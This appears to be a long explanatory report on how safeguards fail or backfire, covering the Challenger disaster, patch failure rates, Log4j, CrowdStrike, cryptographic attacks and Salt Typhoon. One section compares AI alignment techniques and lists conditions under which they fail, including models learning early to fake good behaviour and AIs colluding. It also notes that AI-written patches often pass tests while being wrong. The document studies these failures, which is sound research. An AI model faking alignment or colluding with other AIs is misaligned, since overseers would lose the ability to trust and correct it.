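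Sagan's evidence for overcompensation is mixed. He cites research finding that child-proof caps on aspirin increased poisonings because parents left the bottles within reach. But Gregory Rodgers (2002) later estimated that the caps cut children's deaths from aspirin by about a third.

His account of the space shuttle Challenger is stronger. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in each booster rocket, with the second as a backup to the first. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that the cold would make the first ring slow to seal. Four senior managers at the manufacturer had favoured a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the shuttle broke apart. The managers had treated the rings as independent even though cold could impair both, and took a risk they might otherwise have refused.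 Other explanations remain possible. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept signs of damage as normal.

### Which AI alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers also rely on defence in depth. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it in describing their safety work. Dung and Mai therefore asked whether the main techniques for alignment, meaning training or designing an AI system so that it does not cause harm, would fail in the same conditions. They examined seven:

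- RLHF, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer;
- RLAIF, in which another AI does the rating, following written principles;
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model;
- debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge;
- representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty;
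- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one.

They then judged which techniques would be vulnerable to each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques judged vulnerable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
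| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AIs collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training on bad behaviour spreads to other behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
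| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to current models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses in the table. A company that used all three layers might get little more protection than it would from one. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair because they share only the last weakness in the table. It is an open question whether debate works in practice or would fit into how companies now train models.

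Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they don't estimate how likely each condition is or how likely each technique is to fail under it. This matters because two techniques that share five unlikely weaknesses could be safer together than two that share one likely weakness. Some table entries are also debatable. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write that AIs working on separate parts of a task might do both. Even so, a mediocre technique that fails for different reasons than the existing safeguards may be more useful than a better one that fails for the same reasons.

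### Could safer AI lead to a worse disaster?

Risk compensation usually cancels only part of a safeguard's benefit, but the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that AI safety work could do more harm than good. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. A bystander who knows this should refuse to give it to her.

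Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will at some point have a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

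If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. They do not object to sterile surgical instruments or locks on doors, because these don't make scalpels or burglars more powerful.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first premise, because the same safety work can do harm if failure is certain and help a great deal if it is not. Suppose, in another invented example, that AI grows steadily more powerful and that the damage from a failure equals the number of years before it happens. With a 10% chance of failure each year, the expected damage is 10. Safety work that cuts the yearly chance to 1% raises the expected damage to 100, because the failure still happens, but much later on average. Now suppose that people stop developing AI after 20 years and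 the danger ends. The safety work then cuts the chance of a failure from 88% to 18% and the expected damage from 6.4 to 1.9.

Cappelen and colleagues use the term "optimists" for people who reject the first premise. Optimists think safety can improve faster than danger grows. If the yearly chance of failure started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of ever failing would be only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such progress can last, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect safety requires precision that destruction does not. They add that if AI strengthened both defence and attack, even a brief lead for attack could be disastrous. These are reasons to doubt perfect safety, but they do not show that failure is certain, particularly if people can choose to stop. Dung and Mai cite the same fallibility as a reason to combine several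 techniques.

Others accept that AI will fail but try to limit the damage, which challenges the second premise. A net, for example, lets a climber survive a fall from higher up. Cappelen and colleagues reply that damage control is subject to the same human limits and may delay failures until AI is more powerful. But they concede that giving the climber handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because although the handles would help her get higher, she could also grab them as she fell.

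Another objection is that the first disaster is the wrong thing to measure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times deadlier, but 2,000 fewer people die in all. They agree that the village should be saved, but reply that AI disasters may not be independent in this way. A small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one, and a good safety record might attract money that speeds up the development of dangerous AI.

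The third premise is probably true of some safety measures and false of others. It fits RLHF best, because RLHF makes models more useful as well as less harmful, which gives companies more reason to deploy them. A limit on the computing power developers may use works the other way, because it keeps AI weaker at whatever point it fails. Cappelen and colleagues list restrictions on hardware and bans on some kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support.

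## How often do security patches fail or introduce new flaws?

Software provides better data than nuclear reactors on how often safeguards go wrong, because there are too few reactors and accidents to tell how often reactor safety devices cause accidents. Developers publish thousands of security patches a year, and open-source projects keep a public history of every change, so researchers can count the patches that went wrong. These include incomplete fixes, which leave part of the original flaw open, and bug-introducing fixes, which create a new flaw.

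Qi, Li and Wang (2026) made the largest recent count in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* They found 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's annotated version of the CVE catalogue. Of these, 1,646 listed more than one patch, and the researchers read all of those by hand. They found that 641 CVEs (about 2.6% of the 25,113) involved an incomplete fix and 119 (about 0.5%) involved a fix that introduced a bug. Extra patches were often harmless, as in the 830 cases where developers had to repeat a repair in several versions or projects.

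Qi and colleagues count a CVE in both categories if its first patch left the old hole open and also created a new one, so the two percentages can't simply be added. The share with at least one of these faults is between 2.6% and 3.0%.

### Two faulty patches in Linux

Both of these examples from Qi and colleagues come from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. XFS, one of its file systems, reads a count of each file's access rules from the disk, and a huge count could make a later calculation overflow. A developer added a check that rejected any count above a maximum. But the program stored the count in a variable that could also hold negative values, so it read the largest numbers as negative. For example, 4,294,967,295 became −1, which is below the maximum and passed the check. The complete fix, which changed the variable's type, came 18 days later.

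In the other case, a network device whose name contained illegal characters could crash the kernel. A developer added a call to an existing function that checks names. That function returns a negative number for a bad name and zero or more for a good one, but the developer treated every nonzero result as an error. The kernel then rejected most valid names, a new flaw that could leave users without their network devices. A later patch changed the condition from "not zero" to "below zero".

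Many faulty patches do little harm because developers notice the problem quickly. Qi and colleagues report how long developers took to complete 518 of the incomplete fixes. Developers completed 336 within a day, probably before most users had installed the incomplete version, but took more than a month to complete 37.

### Why the database misses bad patches

The rates of 2.6% and 0.5% are probably too low. The database lists a follow-up patch only if somebody reports it, and developers sometimes repair a bad patch without announcing it. A follow-up may also get its own CVE, so the original entry still shows a single patch, as if the first patch had worked. Around 2020, the catalogue's rules began to put more weight on giving each flaw its own number, which may explain why Qi and colleagues found no CVE issued after that year whose first patch had introduced a new vulnerability.

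Woo, Choi and Lee (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, avoided this problem by looking at the code. They searched the project histories of 8,100 security patches for follow-up changes to the same lines, and found that 476 patches (5.9%) had needed one. For 239 patches (3.0% of all the patches), the follow-up seemed to be for security, but the test was loose, since the word "fix" in the developer's description was enough. Public databases disclosed only 15.4% of the follow-ups. The search also missed some follow-ups. In a set of known bad patches, 28% had follow-ups that did not fit the search pattern.

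How often patches prove unreliable depends heavily on the type of flaw. Only 5 of 1,034 patches for cross-site scripting, a common website flaw with a well-known remedy, needed more work. Over 90% of the unreliable patches were in projects written in C or C++, though these projects supplied only 55% of the sample. Most involved mistakes in handling memory.

### Why other studies found higher rates

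*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) covers 3,094 CVEs in 682 projects. Extrapolating from a sample suggests that the first patch was incomplete for about 7% of these CVEs and introduced an error for about 5%, with at least one of these faults in about 11%. The database listed more than one patch for 11.5% of the CVEs, and a search of the projects' own records raised that share to 22%. Excluding CVEs whose patches had all arrived within 24 hours left 440. In a random sample of 50 of those, the first patch was incomplete in 26 cases and introduced an error in 17, and 4 cases had both faults.

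These rates are several times those Qi and colleagues found, even though Li and Paxson ignored the quick repairs that Qi and colleagues counted. Searching the projects' records probably explains much of the difference. But with a sample of only 50, sampling error alone could put the rate of incomplete fixes between about 5% and 9%. The delays were also longer. The typical incomplete fix took half a year to complete, and the typical bug-introducing fix took a month to correct.

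Fixes for ordinary bugs often fail or introduce new flaws at even higher rates. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes made after release in four operating systems and judged at least 14.8% to 24.4% of them incorrect, counting only mistakes that had affected users. The figure was 39% for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. Developers who had never worked on the files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. The software researcher Capers Jones, quoted in *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), put the share of repairs that add a new defect at roughly 7%, and above 20% in some very complex and badly structured programs.

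People often quote rates of bad fixes without saying what they are a percentage of. Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, found that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs in three Java projects, which does not mean that 9% of fixes were bad.

| Researchers | What they counted | Share that was faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches | 2.6% incomplete, 0.5% bug-introducing |
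| Woo and colleagues | 8,100 security patches | 5.9% needed a follow-up, 3.0% for security |
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 CVEs in 682 projects | About 7% incomplete, 5% bug-introducing |
| Yin and colleagues | Sampled fixes of all kinds in four operating systems | 14.8–24.4% incorrect |
| Gu and colleagues | All bugs in three Java projects | Up to 9% were bad fixes |

Probably between 3% and 11% of open-source security patches are faulty in some way. The upper part of the range is more believable, because all these methods miss cases. Readers can learn little from the table about commercial software, where outsiders usually can't see the code.

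In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found 26 faulty security fixes in the Linux kernel by searching 17 databases and mailing lists for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect". This search could find only failures that somebody had described in those terms, and they don't estimate a failure rate of their own. They cite a rate of 12% from Li and Paxson, which seems to count patches that both failed and introduced new flaws twice. Their 26 cases are more useful for showing why patches fail. Some developers treated the symptoms of a crash and missed its cause. Others repaired one piece of code but overlooked similar pieces elsewhere, or understood the problem but made a mistake in the repair. One such mistake, in 2005, left a small area of memory uncleared and went uncorrected for 1,564 days.

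New code can also reintroduce a flaw that had been completely fixed. In 2017 Linux developers fixed a memory flaw on a dozen types of processor. The next year, other developers added support for a new type by reusing existing code, but their version did not include the fix. Liu and colleagues found the flaw while searching for patches that had not been applied to similar code.

### Log4j in December 2021

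Log4j is a free Java library that many programs use to keep logs. In December 2021 the public learned that an attacker who could get a certain line of text into a log could make Log4j fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the library, released version 2.15.0 to fix the flaw, CVE-2021-44228. Three more CVEs for Log4j followed before the end of the month.

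Only CVE-2021-45046 was a part of the original flaw left unfixed. Version 2.15.0 restricted the dangerous lookups to the user's own machine by default, but according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs*, some non-default configurations still let an attacker crash a program. The later description, reproduced in Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data*, adds that in some environments attackers could also run their own code remotely. Version 2.16.0, released on 13 December, fixed this.

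The other two were separate flaws that predated the first fix. CVE-2021-45105 let a lookup refer to itself over and over. Vumetric, a security firm, lists it as affecting versions back to 2.0-alpha1. CVE-2021-44832 let attackers run code only if they already controlled the library's configuration, and the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities* lists its severity as moderate. This flaw involved the same lookup feature as the original, so a more drastic first repair might have removed it too. Both most likely came to light within weeks because many people were suddenly reading the code.

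One patch in the series was incomplete, but no patch introduced any of the flaws in the three later CVEs. Some early workarounds were also incomplete. Marinho, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, reported Apache's warning that measures it had recommended to users who could not upgrade left other ways to attack. Those users had to delete the code that performed the lookups.

Waiting for the last update would have saved an administrator some repeated work, but it would have left the server open to the worst of the four flaws for more than two weeks, while attackers were scanning the internet for that flaw.

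### Attackers return to patched flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a patch for it. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies such flaws, has checked how many were variants of flaws already reported. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) put the share at 25% and thought that more thorough patching could have prevented those attacks. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 variants among the 18 zero-days found in the first half of 2022. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* put the figure for the whole year at 17 out of 41.

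These numbers cover only the few dozen zero-days that defenders caught attackers using, while the catalogue gained roughly 25,000 CVEs in 2022, so they don't show that 40% of all patches fail. A variant may also be a similar mistake in nearby code that the original patch wasn't meant to fix. The counts do suggest that poor patches, though a small share of the total, cause disproportionate harm. A published patch shows an attacker where the weak code is and what kind of mistake its developers make, so finding a variant may take much less work than finding a new flaw.

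In another article, Stone (2022) traces a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that developers fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were using it by 2022. The original patch was sound, so a 2015 count of incomplete fixes would have recorded it as a success.

### When security software crashes the computer

An update to a security product caused far more disruption than any patch described above. CrowdStrike's Falcon monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, where attackers can't easily disable it but a mistake can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly updates Falcon with files that describe new attack methods.

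On 19 July 2024, an update file for CrowdStrike's Falcon security software required Falcon to check 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory it was not supposed to use, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon had never read it. CrowdStrike's checking tool passed the faulty file because the tool was also designed for 21 values.

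CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to delete the file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

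The missing value was a small error, but it caused widespread damage because CrowdStrike sent the file to every customer at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed before anyone else received it. The company now releases such files in stages and lets customers choose how soon to receive them. It also added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the last value. Microsoft has since required security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, and in 2025 it began working with them to move their products out of the kernel.

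It is harder to say whether Falcon has done more good than harm, because there is no public estimate of how many attacks it stopped on those 8.5 million machines. A single large ransomware attack can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, so the benefit could easily exceed that July's losses.

### Patches written by AI

AI systems now write many patches, but nobody has yet published a failure rate for them that can be compared with the figures for human developers. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, where a patch counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches that three AI tools had written and that had passed the tests of a popular benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. They found that 7.8% failed the developers' full set of tests, and that 29.6% made the program behave differently from the human fix. Of the differing patches they inspected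 by hand, 28.6% were certainly wrong.

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review similar patches. It reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. Some objections were about code quality rather than errors in what the code did.

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.3 model introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers did on the same problems. This ratio is a poor guide to current models, because Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and worked without the tools that let newer systems run and test their own code. In the final of a US government contest in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and patched 43 of them. But the patches were judged mainly by tests, which may miss incomplete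 fixes.

Passing tests is weak evidence that a patch is complete, because a test usually checks one known attack. The XFS patch would have passed a test that used a moderately large number. Qi and colleagues also tested whether seven machine-learning models could spot incomplete fixes by examining the patched code, and all seven were right less than half the time. CodeBERT recognised 39% of vulnerable code in ordinary cases but only 10% of the vulnerable code that incomplete patches had left behind. Qi and colleagues left out large language models, whose training data might have included the answers, so the result applies only to older and smaller systems.

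The most useful figure would be the share of AI-written patches that need a security follow-up within a year or two of release, measured with the same search Woo and colleagues used. Most of these patches are still too recent for this measurement.

### Should people install patches?

The case for patching is strong even at the higher rates. Li and Paxson's figures imply that patching removes 88% of the original risk, even if incomplete fixes achieve nothing and every new bug is as dangerous as the flaw it replaced. Incomplete fixes would leave 7% of the risk, and new bugs would add 5%.

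But some new bugs stop a system from working even when nobody attacks it. Suppose a break-in would cost a company $1 million, and a patch has a 5% chance of causing a $10,000 outage, for an expected cost of $500. If the patch stops 93% of attacks on the flaw, it pays for itself once the chance of a break-in without it exceeds about 0.05%. If the outage would cost as much as the break-in, as it might in a hospital or a power station, the threshold rises to about 5%. Attackers never exploit most published flaws, so when outages are this expensive, it can be reasonable to test a patch for some time before installing it.

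A patch shifts some risk onto people who install it late or refuse it, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch. Li and Paxson found that for more than half of the CVEs in their data, the fix had been visible in the project's public code for over a week before the official announcement. Anyone watching the code could have worked out the flaw and attacked users who did not yet have an update to install.

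An organisation can limit the damage from a bad patch by installing it on a few machines first. How long it should wait before patching the rest depends on how soon attackers are likely to exploit the flaw. With Log4j, even a day's delay was dangerous for a server facing the internet. When a flaw is hard to reach and nobody is known to be exploiting it, trying the patch on 1% of the machines for a day or two adds little risk and would catch a failure as obvious as CrowdStrike's. It would not catch an incomplete fix, because the patched machines would still run normally.

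## Why can cryptography be strong in theory and weak in implementation?

Software developers repair flaws one at a time, and some of the repairs fail. With encryption, defenders gain much more for their effort, because a slightly longer key can vastly increase an attacker's work. But encryption runs on ordinary software and hardware, and some of the defences engineers added there created new ways to attack it.

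### What an extra bit buys

In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values. An attacker who knows no better method than trying every key (exhaustive search) needs 2^n attempts at worst and half that on average.

DES, a US government standard from 1977, had 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The current standard, AES, has keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. The table is based on a much faster, hypothetical machine that tries 10^18 keys a second.

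| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 0.07 seconds |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 11 trillion years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | 4 × 10^51 years |

AES scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. Encrypting with the longer key therefore takes about 40% more computing time, but it multiplies the work of exhaustive search by 2^128.

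RSA gains much less security from each added bit. In this public-key method, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it. The public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and whoever finds the primes can calculate the private key. Mathematicians have found ways to factor large numbers that are much faster than guessing the primes. The work needed for the best of these, the number field sieve, grows far more slowly than 2^n as the key length n increases.

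Regenscheid (2026), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates 3,072-bit RSA as equal in strength to a 128-bit symmetric key. By NIST's usual conversions, 2,048-bit RSA is equivalent to 112 bits and 15,360-bit RSA to 256. Each doubling of the attacker's work therefore takes 64 extra bits of RSA key between 2,048 and 3,072 bits, and 96 between 3,072 and 15,360. The time to use a private key grows roughly with the cube of its length, so moving from 3,072 to 15,360 bits would make decryption about 125 times slower. The attacker's work would grow far more than that, but few websites could handle the slowdown. Many use elliptic curves instead, a public-key method in which a 256-bit key is also equivalent to a 128-bit symmetric key.

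Large quantum computers would change these figures. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum factoring algorithm whose work grows roughly with the cube of the key length. Doubling the length of an RSA key would increase the work about eightfold for both the attacker and the user, so longer keys would no longer give the defender an advantage. Shor's algorithm would also break elliptic-curve cryptography.

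Symmetric keys hold up better against quantum computers. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds a 128-bit key in about 2^64 steps and a 256-bit key in about 2^128, so the work still grows exponentially, but each added bit multiplies it by about 1.4 instead of 2. The steps also have to run one after another, so a million quantum computers sharing a search would finish only about a thousand times sooner than one. NIST believes its approved symmetric methods with 128-bit strength meet at least the lowest of its five categories of post-quantum security, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*.

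Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to break RSA. But spies can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once such a machine exists.

### How SIKE lost its strength

All these figures are based on the best published attack. Somebody may publish a better one, as happened with SIKE, a public-key method designed to resist quantum computers.

SIKE relied on the difficulty of finding a hidden route between two elliptic curves. It developed from SIDH, a scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011, and had attractively small keys. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its competition for new standards. Twenty-five days later, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) described a way to recover the private key. SIDH publishes extra information about each route so that both sides can arrive at the same secret. The attack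 combined this information with a theorem from 1997 that nobody had thought to apply to it.

The smallest version of SIKE was supposed to be about as hard to break as 128-bit AES. Castryck and Decru's first program broke it in about an hour on one processor core, and an improved version took about ten minutes. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports that breaking the largest version took about 20 hours and that the program solved a $50,000 Microsoft challenge in less than five minutes.

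These times show how little the longer keys helped. SIKE's versions differ in the size of a prime number, which has 434 bits in the smallest version and 751 in the largest. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) explains that the work of the best earlier general attack grew with the fourth root of this prime. By that measure, the largest version should have been 2^79 (about 6 × 10^23) times harder to break than the smallest, but it was only about 20 times harder.

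The amount of computation the best known attack needs is therefore only an upper limit on a method's strength, and new research can only lower it. The best evidence that a method is strong is that many capable people have tried to break it for a long time and failed. SIDH had been public for 11 years when it was broken, whereas RSA dates from 1977. NIST's open competition worked as intended, since the attack came before SIKE became a standard. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but combined it with a conventional method, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed the data.

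### Post-quantum standards at the end of 2026

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures, which prove who sent something. NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a web page last updated in June 2026, lists another signature method, FALCON, as still in development. In May 2026, NIST moved nine more signature candidates to a third round of evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*.

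NIST plans to discourage RSA and other methods vulnerable to quantum computers after 2030 and to disallow them after 2035. US agencies must protect their most important systems sooner, replacing key exchange by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031. Replacing a whole method is slower than lengthening a key, which may take only a change of settings. MeriTalk reports NIST's estimate that past transitions took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use.

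ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One mathematical discovery could weaken both, a possible common-cause failure. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM. SecurityWeek reported then that NIST expected a draft standard in early 2026 and a final one in 2027. In October 2026 NIST still listed the standard as under development, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

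For signatures, SLH-DSA already provides an alternative that doesn't use lattices. However, its signatures are 7,856 to 49,856 bytes long, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA, so users who want protection that fails for different reasons need more memory and bandwidth.

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four theoretical papers on a quantum algorithm aimed at some of the lattice mathematics. Anthropic and an outside panel of 21 cryptographers described the attack as "galactic", meaning impractical against keys of realistic size. Two days later, US security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, which the agencies did not name. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts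 urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

None of this resembles SIKE, where anyone could download a working attack within days, but it strengthens the case for finishing HQC and for hybrid systems, which NIST permits. A hybrid combines a conventional method with a post-quantum one, so an attacker has to break both.

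### Fourteen years of padding attacks

TLS is the protocol that protects most web traffic. For years, many TLS connections used a block cipher such as AES, which encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. The sender added a tag to each message so the receiver could detect tampering, then filled the last block with padding bytes in a fixed pattern and encrypted everything. The receiver decrypted the message, checked the padding and checked the tag.

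In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed that the padding check could reveal the message. In CBC, the mode that TLS used, the receiver combines each decrypted block with the encrypted block before it. If an attacker changes the last byte of one encrypted block, the last byte of the next decrypted block changes in a predictable way. The attacker cannot read that byte but can try all 256 changes, and normally only one of them turns it into valid padding. If the receiver's reply shows which one, the attacker can calculate the original byte and move on to the byte before it. The attacker can recover a whole 16-byte block in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, without learning the key.

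TLS made this harder because it encrypted its error messages, ended the connection after an error, and used a new key for the next connection. But in 2003 Vaudenay and three colleagues recovered the password of an email program that logged in repeatedly. They told the errors apart by timing the server, which replied sooner when the padding was wrong because it skipped the tag check.

In response, TLS 1.1, published in 2006, required servers to send the same error message in both cases and to check the tag even when the padding was wrong. Its designers knew that a small timing difference remained, because checking the tag takes longer for a longer message, but they thought it was too small to exploit.

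Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson exploited the small timing difference in the tag calculation in 2013. The calculation processes data in 64-byte chunks, so a message just short enough to need one fewer chunk takes less time, by well under a millionth of a second. They called the attack Lucky Thirteen because the calculation includes 13 bytes of header, which happen to make the lengths line up usefully for the attacker. The basic attack needed about eight million connections to recover one block, and the attacker had to be on the same local network as the server. The 2006 countermeasure was incomplete, but it had made the attack much harder.

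In February 2013, OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of web servers use for TLS, released a fix that made its padding check always read and compare the same bytes, regardless of the padding. But the new code no longer checked that the message had enough data to hold both the tag and the padding, according to the announcement of CVE-2016-2107 (OpenSSL, 2016). When an attacker sent certain messages that were too short, the server returned a different error message. The attacker could use that difference to decrypt traffic without measuring time, as in Vaudenay's original attack.

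The flaw was in code for processors with built-in AES instructions, which were common in servers by then. It lasted more than three years, until Juraj Somorovsky found it in April 2016 with TLS-Attacker, a tool that sends malformed messages to servers. The flaw was hard to exploit, so the repair may still have been worthwhile. But the repaired servers may have been easier to attack than the old ones for someone who could not measure tiny timing differences.

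After better patches failed to end these attacks, TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped CBC altogether. It allows only ciphers that reject an altered message before examining its contents, so an attacker has no separate padding check to exploit.

### A correct answer can give away the key

Bank cards and other smart cards contain secret keys, and a thief who has the card can disturb it, for example with a brief change in voltage. In 1996, researchers at Bellcore found that a single wrong RSA signature from a disturbed card could be enough to calculate the private key. The natural defence was for the card to check each signature and send nothing if it was wrong.

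Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, showed that key bits can leak even when a card checks its result before output. The attacker only needs to know whether the card still gives a correct answer after a temporary fault, and a refusal to answer reveals an error just as a wrong answer would. Cryptographers call this a safe-error attack because the attacker learns something even from a fault that leaves the answer correct.

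In *A Countermeasure Against One Physical Cryptanalysis May Benefit Another Attack*, Yen, Kim and colleagues (2001) directed this kind of attack at another defence. A simple card works through its RSA key one bit at a time, squaring for every bit and doing an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. Someone who measures the card's power use can see the extra multiplications and read off the key. Designers therefore made the card multiply every time and discard the result when the bit was 0.

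That defence hides the pattern in the power use, but it creates multiplications that don't affect the answer. The attacker disturbs the multiplication for one bit:

- if the bit is 1, the answer is wrong and the card refuses to send it;
- if the bit is 0, the card throws away the damaged result and sends a correct answer.

Each well-aimed fault reveals one bit, so a 2,048-bit key takes about 2,048 faults. Factoring the public key would take around 2^112 steps.

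The dummy multiplication created this leak, not the final check. Without the check, the attacker would have received a wrong answer and learned at least as much. The dummy multiplication may still improve security overall, because measuring power, which it guards against, is easier than disturbing a particular step of a calculation. One remedy is to disguise the key with a fresh random number for every calculation, so that an attacker cannot combine bits learned from different runs.

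In *Infective Computation and Dummy Rounds*, Gierlichs, Schmidt and Tunstall proposed a defence for block ciphers that needs no final check for faults. The device mixes dummy rounds with real ones at random, and a fault scrambles the output into something useless to the attacker. Within about two years, other researchers published attacks on this design too.

### Wiretaps and the Salt Typhoon intrusions

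Sometimes a law requires a way around encryption. In 1994 the US Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) because it feared that new technology would stop the police from tapping phones. The act requires phone companies to design networks that let them intercept a customer's communications and deliver them to the government when it has legal authority. Congress meant this to protect the public from crime and espionage.

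In 2024 investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into US phone companies. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the group reached at least nine companies and breached the interception systems of several, where it could find police wiretap requests. The group stole call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. A joint statement by the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds that the group copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests". Such information could show a foreign spy service which of its agents the US had discovered.

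The intruders probably did not get in through the interception systems. An FBI official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024) said these systems were not necessarily the entry point in every case. At two companies, the intruders had explored other parts of the network before moving to the interception system. The intruders used publicly known flaws that the companies had not fixed and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order from the US communications regulator. Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) revealed that a report for CISA had warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks in 2022.

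Without CALEA, Salt Typhoon would probably still have broken in and stolen call records. The interception systems made the break-in worse by giving the intruders a concentrated source of secrets. An earlier case in Greece shows the harm of built-in access more clearly. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders secretly activated the interception function in Vodafone Greece's equipment and used it to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

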